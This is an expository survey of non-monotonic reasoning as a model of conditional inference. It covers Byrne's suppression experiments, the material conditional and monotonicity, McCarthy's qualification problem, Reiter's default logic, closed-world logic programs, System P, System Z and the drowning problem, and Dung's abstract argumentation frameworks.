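# Non-monotonic reasoning and argumentation as models of conditional inference

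## Conditionals and why their conclusions can be withdrawn

In non-monotonic reasoning, new information can take away a conclusion that older information supported. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study it, and much of their work concerns sentences of the form "if p then q", which logicians call conditionals. A standard example comes from the psychologist Ruth Byrne's *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989). Suppose that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. We can conclude that she will study late in the library, but this looks less safe if someone mentions that the library may be closed. Nearly all of Byrne's participants drew the conclusion from the two premises alone, but only 38% did so when they also read "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", although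 nobody had told them that the student had no essay or that the first conditional was false.

Taking the conclusion back seems sensible, but classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, does not allow it. In classical logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true whenever all of them are true, so it still follows when more premises are added.

### Four inferences

In "if p then q", p is the antecedent and q the consequent. Someone who accepts the conditional and then learns whether p is true, or whether q is true, can try four inferences.

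| Inference | New information | Conclusion | In classical logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | She has an essay (p) | She will study late (q) | Valid |
| Modus tollens | She will not study late (not-q) | She has no essay (not-p) | Valid |
| Affirming the consequent | She will study late (q) | She has an essay (p) | Invalid |
| Denying the antecedent | She has no essay (not-p) | She will not study late (not-q) | Invalid |

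The verdicts in the last column depend on when a conditional counts as true. Classical logic uses the material conditional, which is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise.

| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

An inference is valid if no row of the truth table makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The premises of modus ponens, p and "if p then q", are both true only in the top row, where q is also true. The premises of modus tollens, not-q and "if p then q", are both true only in the bottom row, where p is false. Affirming the consequent is invalid because its premises, q and "if p then q", are both true in two rows, and p is false in one of them. In that row the student has no essay but goes to the library anyway, perhaps because she has a textbook to read. Denying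 the antecedent is invalid because of the same row.

People still often accept the two invalid inferences, partly because "if" can suggest "if and only if". A parent who says "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" usually means that without the homework there will be no television. On this biconditional reading the third row is false, so p and q always have the same truth value and all four inferences are valid. A person who affirms the consequent may therefore have made a mistake in logic, or may have understood the sentence differently from the experimenter. Listeners' knowledge of the subject usually determines whether they take p to be merely sufficient for q or also necessary.

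The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces the material conditional to Philo of Megara, in antiquity, and then to Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879 and Whitehead and Russell's of 1910. The material conditional is simple and serves mathematical proof well, which was a large part of what Frege and Russell wanted from it. Frege granted that it misses some ordinary uses of "if". It makes "if p then q" true whenever p is false or q is true. So at least one of the sentences "if John is a physician, he is red-haired" and "if John is red-haired, he is a physician" must be true.

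### Monotonicity and what it costs

Write Γ for a set of premises, φ for a sentence and Γ ⊨ φ for "Γ entails φ". Logicians call an entailment relation monotonic if it meets this condition for every Γ, Δ and φ:

If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ φ.

Here Γ ∪ Δ is the set Γ with the premises in Δ added. To see that classical logic meets the condition, suppose that φ is true in every case in which all of Γ is true. Any case in which all of Γ ∪ Δ is true is also one in which all of Γ is true, so φ is true there too. The computer scientist John McCarthy makes the same point about proofs in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. Each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a proof from one set of premises is also a proof from any larger set that contains it.

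This has odd results in the student example. We can add the premise "if the library is closed, she will not study late in the library". Classical logic still yields the conclusion that she will study late there, and from this it follows by modus tollens that the library is not closed, even though the premises that led to this conclusion concern only her essay and where she studies. If we then add that the library is in fact closed, the four premises cannot all be true, so classical logic permits any conclusion, including both that she will study late in the library and that she will not. The contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Classical logic does not allow the natural response, which is to keep all four sentences as reasonable things to have said and drop the conclusion.

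Non-monotonic inference differs from ordinary correction of a mistake. According to the encyclopedia entry *Non-monotonic inference* (2005), new information may force a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion even though the reasoner has retracted none of the original premises.

In classical logic, "if p then q" implies "if p and r then q" for any r, an inference called strengthening the antecedent. It is valid because, by the truth table, the longer conditional is false only when p and r are true and q is false, and "if p then q" is then false too. But it gives implausible results with everyday conditionals. For example, "if the student has an essay, she will study late in the library" implies "if the student has an essay and the library burned down yesterday, she will study late in the library."

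Ernest Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, gave an example that later writers repeat: if Brown wins the election, Smith will retire to private life. Strengthening the antecedent then implies that if Brown wins but Smith has died before the vote, Smith will still retire. Adams thought the mistake was to ask whether such sentences are true, and proposed asking when a person is justified in asserting them. His test was whether a bet on "if p then q" would be reasonable. Such a bet is in force only if p turns out true, and it is reasonable if it is much more likely to be won than lost.

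A made-up example shows how this blocks the inference. Suppose Brown wins in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, and Smith retires in 48 of those and dies before the election in the other two. A bet on "if Brown wins, Smith will retire" wins 48 times and loses twice. A bet on the strengthened conditional applies only in the two futures where Brown wins and Smith dies, and it loses both times. If the first bet could not lose, neither could the second. Adams uses this to explain why such fallacies are hard to find in mathematics, where people assert a conditional only when they have a proof, and easy to find in everyday talk, where people assert one when it is probable enough.

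Not everyone takes such cases as evidence against the classical account. Silva (2019), in *The Logical Web*, argues that the logics philosophers designed to avoid them are ad hoc. A defender of the material conditional can also point out that no true premises have led to a false conclusion. If Smith dies and Brown wins, "if Brown wins, Smith will retire" was false all along, and the speaker did not know it. This reply is consistent, but almost every everyday conditional has some exception, so a speaker who accepts the reply can seldom be confident that an "if" sentence covers every case. The speaker must still explain why people are right to rely on such sentences.

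Most logicians of conditionals reject strengthening the antecedent, and none of the nine main systems that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares allows it. Rejecting that step does not by itself let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion, though. In the best-known of these systems, those of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "she has an essay" and "if she has an essay, she will study late" entail that she will study late, even after the library burns down. A reasoner who uses these systems can refuse to infer "if she has an essay and the library has burned down, she will study late", but must give up the original conditional on learning of the fire. Keeping the conditional while withdrawing the conclusion requires a non-monotonic entailment relation.

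### Why nobody can finish the list of exceptions

A defender of classical logic can blame the sentence instead of the logic, arguing that "if she has an essay, she will study late in the library" is careless shorthand for a conditional with a longer antecedent: if she has an essay, and the library is open, and she is well, and so on. On this view, once the antecedent is complete, modus ponens never yields a conclusion that has to be withdrawn.

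A conditional can be treated as having no exceptions when someone has fixed all the relevant conditions in advance. A theorem lists its hypotheses, so a counterexample shows that there is a mistake. In everyday matters, the conditions can't all be listed. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of requirements grows, someone will think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

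McCarthy's example is the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When told to forget bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. All of these possibilities are consistent with the puzzle as stated, but ordinary people set them aside.

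Even if somebody completed the list of conditions, the conditional would be hard to use. Modus ponens requires the whole antecedent, so before concluding that the student will be in the library, one would have to establish that it is open, that she is well, that no fire alarm will go off, and so on to the end of the list. Each added condition makes the conditional safer to assert but gives the reasoner one more thing to establish. A reasoner who wanted certainty would therefore reach no conclusion, even on an ordinary day when nothing is wrong.

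A shorter formula, "unless something prevents it", covers every exception, including those that nobody has thought of. But McCarthy observed that, read as a plain statement of fact, "a tool can be used for its purpose unless something prevents its use" seems to mean only that the tool can be used unless it can't. To use the formula, a reasoner must be able to infer "nothing prevents it" from "I know of nothing that prevents it". No monotonic logic can license that inference in general, because learning of an obstacle would have to cancel the conclusion.

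Legal conclusions can also be withdrawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a claim to have a contract can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of special circumstances. A judge decides on the facts that the two parties present, without first ruling out every such circumstance, and the conclusion stands unless one of them raises something that defeats it. The same entry extends the point to scientific laws that hold only when other things are equal. Scientists know that there are exceptions they have not met and may not be able to imagine, so anyone who stated such a law with a supposedly full list of exceptions would be claiming more than they know.

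Adams's approach uses probability instead, so a speaker need not list the exceptions, only judge that together they are unlikely. McCarthy argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have thought of sea monsters at all, let alone assigned them a probability. His objection is strong for puzzles and stories, where there is no sensible answer to how likely a bridge is. It has less force against Adams's own examples, such as whether John will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane, because people can and do estimate those odds.

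### Which logic, which reasoner

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions: which logic is correct, how people reason, and how an AI system should reason.

The monotonicity of classical entailment is a theorem, so no experiment could overturn it. Philosophers can dispute whether the material conditional captures "if", and whether preserving truth in every case is the only relation between premises and conclusions that deserves the name of logic. They can also deny that good reasoning has to be valid. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, starts from perception. If a wall looks grey, that justifies the belief that it is grey, even though walls can look grey without being so. Someone who agrees with Pollock could keep all of classical logic as the theory of deduction and treat the withdrawal of conclusions as part of the theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's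 entry on defeasible reasoning likewise separates work that treats the subject as a branch of epistemology from work that treats it as a branch of logic.

Psychological findings about how people reason do not directly settle questions about logic. The drop in Byrne's experiment, for example, is compatible with both monotonic and non-monotonic accounts of human deduction. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, explain it without any unusual notion of validity. In their theory, a conditional is true if the consequent holds in every situation that the conversation has made relevant and in which the antecedent holds. Mentioning the library's hours makes situations in which the library is closed relevant, so the first conditional is no longer true. Because the listener has changed the premise, the logic can stay monotonic. Choosing between the two accounts therefore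 needs other grounds. What people know about the content also matters, even in algebra, where *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that training people on examples improved their conditional reasoning.

An AI system that copied human reasoning would copy people's errors along with their good sense, and the ideal rules may take too much computation to apply. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of theories of how an agent should change its beliefs, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that the dominant theory leads to co-NP-complete computations, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large input. A designer may therefore have good reason to build something that neither the best logic nor the best psychology recommends. McCarthy remarked that a program that has jumped to a conclusion might act on it at once or first look for facts that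 would change its plan, and which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Different evidence bears on each question. Proofs about a formal system show exactly which conclusions it allows and which it withdraws when premises are added, but not whether anyone reasons that way. Experiments on people show what they conclude from particular sentences under particular instructions. Tests of language models measure agreement with an answer key, so a poor score may reflect a doubtful key as well as poor reasoning. Implemented systems, some of which combine a language model with a formal record of which arguments attack which, can show that a method works on the tasks its builders tried.

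## Logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn

Computer scientists began to build non-monotonic logics in the late 1970s, partly because they wanted programs that could use rules with exceptions and make plans. A planning program has to assume that most things stay as they are, for example that moving a chair does not change the colour of the walls. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński point out in a survey chapter that such a persistence rule is non-monotonic, because it does not apply when the known effects of an action contradict it. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a special issue to the subject, which included McCarthy's *Circumscription* and a paper by Raymond Reiter that became the standard treatment of defaults.

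### Default logic

Reiter kept classical logic and added new rules of inference to it. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), the report version of the 1980 paper, he describes the conclusions of these rules as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. Each rule, or default, has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A reasoner who believes the prerequisite may draw the conclusion if the justification is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes. "Birds fly" becomes "x is a bird : x flies / x flies". The reasoner does not have to prove the justification, and so can conclude that a bird flies when they know of nothing that prevents it.

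Byrne's student example shows how default logic differs from classical logic. A reasoner who knows that the student has an essay and holds the default "she has an essay : she studies late in the library / she studies late in the library" can conclude that she studies late in the library. If the reasoner then learns that the library is closed, and that the student will not study late there if it is closed, these facts contradict the default's justification. The default no longer applies, so the reasoner withdraws the conclusion but keeps the default, and no contradiction arises.

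A default theory consists of a set W of sentences that the reasoner takes as certain and a set D of defaults. The difficulty is that "everything else the reasoner believes" includes the results of other defaults, which in turn depend on what the reasoner believes. Reiter's definition deals with this by guessing a set of sentences E and then checking it:

1. Start with W.
2. Add every classical consequence of the sentences collected so far, and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is among them and whose justification does not contradict E.
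3. Repeat until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* defines an extension as a set E with E = G(E). For any set S, G(S) is the smallest set that contains the initial facts W, is closed under classical consequence, and contains the conclusion of each default whose prerequisite is in G(S) and whose justification is consistent with S.

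The best-known test case comes from Reiter and Criscuolo's *On Interacting Defaults* (1981). Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the guess E contains "Nixon is a pacifist", the Quaker default applies, the Republican default does not because E contradicts its justification, and the construction returns E. Guessing that Nixon is not a pacifist works equally well. If E leaves the question open, both defaults apply and the construction returns a contradiction, so that guess fails. The theory therefore has two extensions. Logicians call the example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

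There are two usual ways to draw conclusions from several extensions. A cautious (or sceptical) reasoner accepts only what is in all of them, and so does not conclude either way about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A bold (or credulous) reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one, so "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" both count as conclusions, though no extension contains both. The cautious reasoner can still reach a conclusion in a longer version of the example, which is one of the 20 patterns on which *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 language models: Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and doves and hawks are both politically active. If nobody can be both a dove and a hawk, there are again two extensions, but Nixon is politically active in each, so the cautious reasoner accepts that he is.

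If Tweety is a penguin, all penguins are birds, birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, default logic again gives two extensions, and Tweety flies in only one of them. Almost everyone thinks the rule about penguins should take precedence, because penguins are a more specific class than birds. The definition of an extension doesn't take specificity into account, so whoever writes the rules has to build it in, for instance by changing the default about birds to "x is a bird : x flies and x is not a penguin / x flies".

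That change has a price. Defaults whose justification is the same as their conclusion are called normal, and for theories that contain only normal defaults Reiter proved that at least one extension always exists. These theories are also semi-monotonic: if someone adds another normal default, every old extension survives inside a new one. A bold conclusion that rests on a few defaults can therefore be proved from those few, without looking at the others. Reiter and Criscuolo found that defaults of the amended kind lose both guarantees. Here is a made-up example with three friends:

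- Ann comes to dinner, if it is consistent that she comes and Bob does not.
- Bob comes, if it is consistent that he comes and Carl does not.
- Carl comes, if it is consistent that he comes and Ann does not.

No guess for E passes the check. If only Ann comes in E, the second default also brings Bob, which blocks the default that brought Ann. By symmetry, the same happens if only Bob or only Carl comes. If two or three of them come, at least one has no default supporting the visit. If nobody comes, all three defaults apply and bring all three people.

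Default logic is also hard to compute. Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that even with simple propositional sentences, deciding whether an extension exists is complete for a complexity class one level above NP. Roughly, a program has to search for the right guess, and checking each guess involves consistency tests that are also hard. Even so, default logic became a common reference point for later work, and Phan Minh Dung proved in 1995 that it is a special case of his theory of abstract argumentation.

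### Closed worlds and abnormality

An airline timetable lists only the flights that exist, so a traveller who finds no direct flight between two cities concludes that there is none. Reiter's 1978 survey, *On Reasoning by Default*, discusses this closed-world assumption as one of several kinds of default reasoning already used in AI. His reason for it, which Brachman and Levesque (2005) repeat in their lecture slides, is that negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Storing only the positive facts and treating everything else as false therefore takes less space.

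The closed-world assumption adds the negation of every simple statement that the stored facts do not entail. It works well for plain lists of facts but badly for statements containing "or". For example, if the only stored fact is that a flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2, that fact entails neither "gate 1" nor "gate 2", so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the stored fact.

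Logic programs avoid this by allowing only rules with a single conclusion. A rule has the form "A if B and not C", and a programming language such as Prolog counts "not C" as true when the attempt to prove C fails. Exceptions then need only one extra condition. "If she has an essay, she will study late in the library" becomes:

- She studies late if she has an essay and nothing is abnormal.
- Something is abnormal if the library is closed.
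- She has an essay.

No rule or fact supports "the library is closed", so the program treats it as false. The only rule for abnormality requires the library to be closed, so "something is abnormal" is also false, and the program concludes that she studies late. If we add the fact that the library is closed, the situation becomes abnormal and that conclusion no longer follows. The program then concludes that she does not study late, because it has no other way to prove that she does. We can add further exceptions, such as illness, as new rules for abnormality without changing the first rule.

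The wording of an exception can change the conclusion. Suppose the second rule is "something is abnormal if the library is not open". Nobody has stated that the library is open, so "open" counts as false, the situation counts as abnormal, and the conclusion no longer follows, even though nothing has gone wrong. "Closed" and "not open" mean the same in English, but they have opposite effects here because the program treats whichever word it has no information about as false. This sensitivity is a nuisance for programmers, and it has also interested psychologists, some of whom use closed-world programs to model people's answers in experiments like Byrne's.

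The same assumption turns "if" into "if and only if". When the rules list every way of reaching a conclusion, she studies late exactly when she has an essay and nothing is abnormal. Affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent are then acceptable, as on the biconditional reading, until someone adds another rule, such as "she studies late if she has a textbook to read and nothing is abnormal". The programmer is responsible for whether the list is complete. Assuming completeness is reasonable for a timetable, but a patient's file may omit a disease that nobody has tested for, and a program that treats the omission as good health will be wrong without any warning.

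If no statement in a propositional program depends on its own negation, the program has a single intended set of conclusions, which a computer can find quickly. Other programs can have several solutions or none, as in default logic. The rules "A if not B" and "B if not A" together allow two solutions, and "A if not A" alone allows none. Under the standard "stable model" reading, the rule "A if B and not C" behaves exactly like the default "B : not C / A".

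McCarthy's circumscription uses abnormality too, but in ordinary classical sentences such as "every bird that is not abnormal flies", and it considers only interpretations in which as few things as possible are abnormal. In an example from Brachman and Levesque, Chilly is a bird that does not fly and Tweety is a different bird. Classical logic allows Tweety to be abnormal as well, but circumscription rules this out, so it follows that Tweety flies. Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic adds sentences about the reasoner's own beliefs, such as "if I do not believe that this bird cannot fly, it flies". Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue that Reiter's logic captures Moore's idea better than Moore's own logic does.

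### Reasoning from the most normal cases

By the late 1980s there were many non-monotonic systems and little agreement on what a good one should do. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), complained that researchers had almost always described these systems by the property they lack, monotonicity. They set out to find positive properties that every reasonable system should have.

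Kraus and colleagues also thought that existing systems blurred the important distinction between "if it is a penguin, it normally flies" and "normally, either it is not a penguin or it flies". The first is false, but the second is true because most things aren't penguins. In circumscription, the natural translations of the two are "if it is a penguin and not abnormal, it flies" and "if it is not abnormal, then if it is a penguin it flies", which are logically equivalent. In default logic, the natural translations behave identically once the reasoner knows that the thing is a penguin. A user of circumscription can give the two abnormalities different priorities, but Kraus and colleagues object that there is no standard procedure for choosing them.

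Their own proposal makes "if p, normally q" a basic expression, written here as p ⇒ q. A knowledge base is a set of such conditionals. Facts about the case at hand go on the left. A reasoner who knows only p concludes every q for which p ⇒ q can be derived from the knowledge base. If the reasoner then learns r, the conclusions are instead every q for which (p and r) ⇒ q can be derived. The derivations follow six rules, which together make up System P.

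| Rule | Given | Derive |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | nothing | p ⇒ p |
| Left logical equivalence | p ⇒ r, with p and q logically equivalent | q ⇒ r |
| Right weakening | p ⇒ q, with r a classical consequence of q | p ⇒ r |
| And | p ⇒ q and p ⇒ r | p ⇒ (q and r) |
| Or | p ⇒ r and q ⇒ r | (p or q) ⇒ r |
| Cautious monotony | p ⇒ q and p ⇒ r | (p and q) ⇒ r |

Cautious monotony is a weaker form of monotonicity in which learning something already expected does not remove any conclusion. In an example from Kraus and colleagues, if we expect rain tonight and expect a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow, then learning that it is raining should not make us stop expecting Fireball to win.

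It is hard to object to the principle that learning something already believed should not remove other beliefs, but default logic violates it. David Makinson showed that this can happen even when every default is normal. For example, the defaults might be that Dana normally comes, and that if Dana or Eli comes, Dana normally does not. This pair is odd but legitimate. With no further facts, the only extension has Dana coming, so it also contains "Dana or Eli comes". If a friend then confirms that Dana or Eli is coming, the second default can apply first, which creates a second extension in which Eli comes and Dana does not. A cautious reasoner, who accepts only what is in every extension, then no longer believes that Dana is coming.

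The rules of System P can be interpreted in terms of possible situations, some more normal than others. On this reading, p ⇒ q holds if q is true in all the most normal situations in which p is true. Kraus and colleagues proved that, apart from a technical condition for infinite cases, the rules hold under every such ordering of situations, and any set of conditionals that obeys the rules comes from some ordering. Strengthening the antecedent fails because adding a condition can change which situations are the most normal. In the most normal situations in which the student has an essay, the library is open. The most normal situations in which she has an essay and the library has burned down are different, and she may be at home in all of them.

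Kraus and colleagues prove that any system with their basic rules must allow strengthening the antecedent if it allows either chaining (from p ⇒ q and q ⇒ r to p ⇒ r) or contraposition (from p ⇒ q to not-q ⇒ not-p). System P rejects strengthening the antecedent, so it has neither rule, although particular instances of both can still be derivable.

System P handles the penguin example without an explicit exception in the rule about birds. The knowledge base contains penguin ⇒ bird, penguin ⇒ does not fly, and bird ⇒ flies. Cautious monotony applied to the first two gives (penguin and bird) ⇒ does not fly, so the more specific rule takes precedence. It also follows that birds are normally not penguins. From (penguin and bird) ⇒ does not fly, the inference rules give bird ⇒ (not a penguin or does not fly). Combining this with bird ⇒ flies by And, then applying right weakening, gives bird ⇒ not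 a penguin.

*What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) gives a new proof that System P allows the same inferences as Adams's probabilistic account of conditionals. On that account, a conclusion follows if its probability can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by making the probabilities of the premises close enough to 1. A fixed threshold would not support all of System P's inferences. Suppose "normally" meant "with a probability of at least 85 per cent", that 90 per cent of p-cases are q-cases, and that 90 per cent of the cases with both p and q are r-cases. Then p ⇒ q and (p and q) ⇒ r both hold, but as few as 81 per cent of p-cases may be r-cases, so p ⇒ r can fail, though System P derives it.

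System P's weakness is that it derives too little. From "birds fly" alone it doesn't follow that red birds fly, because some orderings make red birds abnormal. Lehmann and Magidor call this "particularly annoying", since a reasoner with no information about red birds should presumably treat them like other birds. They argue for a seventh rule, rational monotony: if p ⇒ r holds and p ⇒ not-q does not, then (p and q) ⇒ r. Under this rule, only information that the reasoner expected to be false can remove a conclusion. For example, they say that if we think the party will normally be great, but not that it would be great if Peter came, we must expect Peter to stay away.

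Robert Stalnaker proposed a counterexample to rational monotony involving three composers. We believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Then we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. We no longer know the nationality of either, but still think that Satie is French. For all we believe, Verdi and Satie may be compatriots too. If we learn that they are, rational monotony requires us to keep believing that Satie is French, and hence that all three are. But all three could just as well be Italian. A defender can answer that changing one nationality departs less from our original beliefs than changing two, which would favour the conclusion that all three are French. The dispute is over whether that is a good reason to believe it.

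### System Z

Rational monotony corresponds to orderings in which every situation has a rank, with 0 for the most normal. Lehmann and Magidor proved that accepting whatever holds in all the ranked orderings that satisfy a set of defaults gives exactly the conclusions of System P, so it still does not follow that red birds fly. To get more conclusions, one has to choose a particular ranking. Judea Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, chooses the one in which every situation is as normal as the defaults allow.

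The method first ranks the defaults. A default gets rank 0 if its antecedent and consequent can both be true without breaking any other default. "Birds fly" has rank 0 because a flying bird that is not a penguin breaks neither "penguins are birds" nor "penguins do not fly". "Penguins are birds" fails the test, because a penguin that is a bird breaks "birds fly" if it doesn't fly and "penguins do not fly" if it does. "Penguins do not fly" also fails, because a flightless penguin breaks "birds fly" if it is a bird and "penguins are birds" if it is not. We then set "birds fly" aside and repeat the test with the other two. A flightless penguin that is a bird conforms to both, so both have rank 1.

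Each situation now gets rank 0 if it breaks no default, and otherwise one more than the highest rank among the defaults it breaks. These are the four situations with a penguin in them:

| Situation | Defaults broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A bird that does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
| A bird that flies | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| Not a bird, does not fly | penguins are birds | 2 |
| Not a bird, flies | both penguin defaults | 2 |

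A conditional p ⇒ q holds if the lowest rank among situations with p and q is below the lowest rank among situations with p and not-q. "Penguins do not fly" holds because these ranks are 1 and 2. Colours do not affect any rank, so green birds fly and black penguins do not. In the Nixon diamond both defaults have rank 0, and a Republican Quaker has rank 1 whether or not he is a pacifist, so nothing follows about his pacifism. The single ranking gives one set of conclusions, whereas default logic gave two extensions.

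Lehmann and Magidor's own construction, the rational closure, gives the same results for finite sets of defaults. Their algorithm for computing it needs at most on the order of n² satisfiability checks for n defaults, and it runs in polynomial time when the rules have a suitably simple form. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) calls the rational closure the basic form of entailment for such knowledge bases, on which bolder forms can build.

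System Z allows more conclusions than System P, but adding a default to its knowledge base can remove some of them. In System P, adding a default never removes a conclusion; conclusions disappear only when the facts on the left of the conditional change. For example, if the knowledge base contains only "birds fly", System Z concludes that birds that are penguins fly, because it has no information about penguins. Adding "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" reverses that conclusion.

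### Penguins without wings

A fourth default, "birds have wings", would also have rank 0, because a flying, winged bird that isn't a penguin conforms to it and breaks no other default. The most normal winged penguin is a bird that does not fly, so it breaks "birds fly" and has rank 1. The most normal wingless penguin is a bird that neither flies nor has wings. It breaks both "birds fly" and "birds have wings", but both defaults have rank 0, so it too has rank 1. Because the two are tied, System Z gives no answer on whether penguins have wings. Penguins lose every other property they would have inherited from birds simply because they are exceptional with respect to flying. Researchers call this the drowning problem.

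Lehmann and Magidor noticed this consequence of the rational closure and defended it. Suppose that most Swedes are blond and tall, and that we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. They would have no expectation about whether he is blond, because short Swedes are exceptional and we have no specific information about them. If we later learn that most short Swedes are blond, we can add that default. But if the system had inferred it by itself and only half of short Swedes turned out to be blond, adding a default could not correct the mistake, since "short Swedes are normally not blond" would also be false.

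This is a good argument about Swedes, whose height and hair colour might well be connected. It is less convincing about penguins, because most people would want to infer that they have wings. Accepting it also means that whoever writes the knowledge base must list every ordinary property of every exceptional class. Human intuition may not settle the matter, since experiments have found, according to Kirkpatrick and Sterken, that people often resist default inferences about individuals that they know to violate other defaults.

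The lexicographic closure resolves the tie by counting the defaults that each situation breaks, starting with those of the highest rank and moving down. The winged penguin breaks one default of rank 0 and the wingless penguin breaks two, so the closure supports the conclusion that penguins have wings. The same method supports the conclusion that Nixon is politically active in the version with hawks and doves, which default logic allowed and System Z does not. But the answer then depends on how people phrase their defaults. If someone writes "birds fly and have wings" as a single default, the winged and the wingless penguin each break it once, and it no longer follows that penguins have wings. The computation is also harder, as the problem is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard.

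Another repair, which uses the principle of maximum entropy, gives each default a penalty and ranks situations by the total penalty of the defaults they break. The penalties are set so that, for each default, the most normal situation that breaks it is exactly one step less normal than the most normal one that conforms to it. "Birds fly" and "birds have wings" each get a penalty of 1, and the two penguin defaults get 2 each. A winged, flightless penguin then has a total of 1 and a wingless one has a total of 2, so it follows that penguins have wings. This would not follow if the first two defaults were merged, for the same reason as before. Either method allows the conclusion that Jon is blond, provided that "Swedes are tall" and "Swedes are blond" are separate defaults, but Lehmann and Magidor's objection to that conclusion still stands.

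## Arguments, attacks and defences in abstract form

System Z and its relatives settle conflicts between defaults by ranking situations. Another approach uses no ranking and relies only on which arguments count against which. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) started from the idea that, in everyday disputes, it is reasonable to believe a statement if the argument for it can survive the arguments against it.

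### Frameworks and the grounded extension

An argumentation framework, in Dung's sense, is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of them. The pair (x, y) means that x attacks y. People usually draw a framework as a graph with an arrow for each attack. The arguments have no internal structure, so all that matters about an argument is what it attacks and what attacks it.

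Take three arguments about the student with an essay:

- a: She has an essay to write, so she will study late in the library.
- b: The library's website lists it as closed tonight, so she will not study there.
- c: Nobody has updated the website since last term, so it is no guide to tonight.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. Dung's definitions apply to any set S of arguments:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S, itself included.
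- S defends an argument x if, for every y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The set {a, c} is admissible because c attacks b, the only attacker of a. The set {a} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so every set defends it, including the empty set.

Now let F(S) be the set of all the arguments that S defends. Starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly gives:

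1. F(∅) = {c}. Only c has no attackers.
2. F({c}) = {a, c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b.
3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. Nothing changes, so the process stops.

The result, {a, c}, is the grounded extension, which Dung defines as the smallest set S with F(S) = S. Every framework has exactly one because F is monotonic. If T contains S, then T contains every counter-attacker in S, so it defends everything that S defends. Each step therefore keeps the arguments that earlier steps accepted. In a finite framework with n arguments, at most n steps can add arguments.

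If we remove c, the same procedure gives F(∅) = {b} and then F({b}) = {b}, so a is no longer accepted. If a conversation introduces a, b and c in that order, the accepted set is {a}, then {b}, then {a, c}. So although F is monotonic within any one framework, adding arguments to a framework can remove others from the accepted set.

Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker says that the second's government is blocking negotiations because it does not recognise his. The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, and if the exchange ended there, neither would be in the grounded extension. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This third argument attacks the second speaker's reply, and nothing attacks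 it, so F(∅) contains it. Applying F again adds the first speaker's original argument.

The framework takes no account of whether the accusation is true or fair. It accepts any argument that nobody has answered, so acceptance depends on which arguments people have put forward. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper, separates acceptance from belief for a similar reason. Its example is someone who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing it.

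### Complete, preferred and stable extensions

The return of a after c defeats b is called reinstatement. Dung builds it into the definition of a complete extension, which is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. An argumentation semantics is a rule that picks out certain sets as extensions, and Dung defines two more:

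- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, meaning that no admissible set contains it and something else besides.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The definition of a preferred extension does not mention reinstatement, but Dung proved that preferred extensions satisfy it too. His Fundamental Lemma states that if S is admissible and defends x, then adding x to S gives another admissible set. Suppose x were in conflict with some member of S. Then S attacks x, either because that member attacks x or because x attacks the member and S defends its members. Since S defends x, it must attack whichever of its members attacks x, which is impossible because S is conflict-free. A preferred extension is a maximal admissible set, so it contains every argument it defends.

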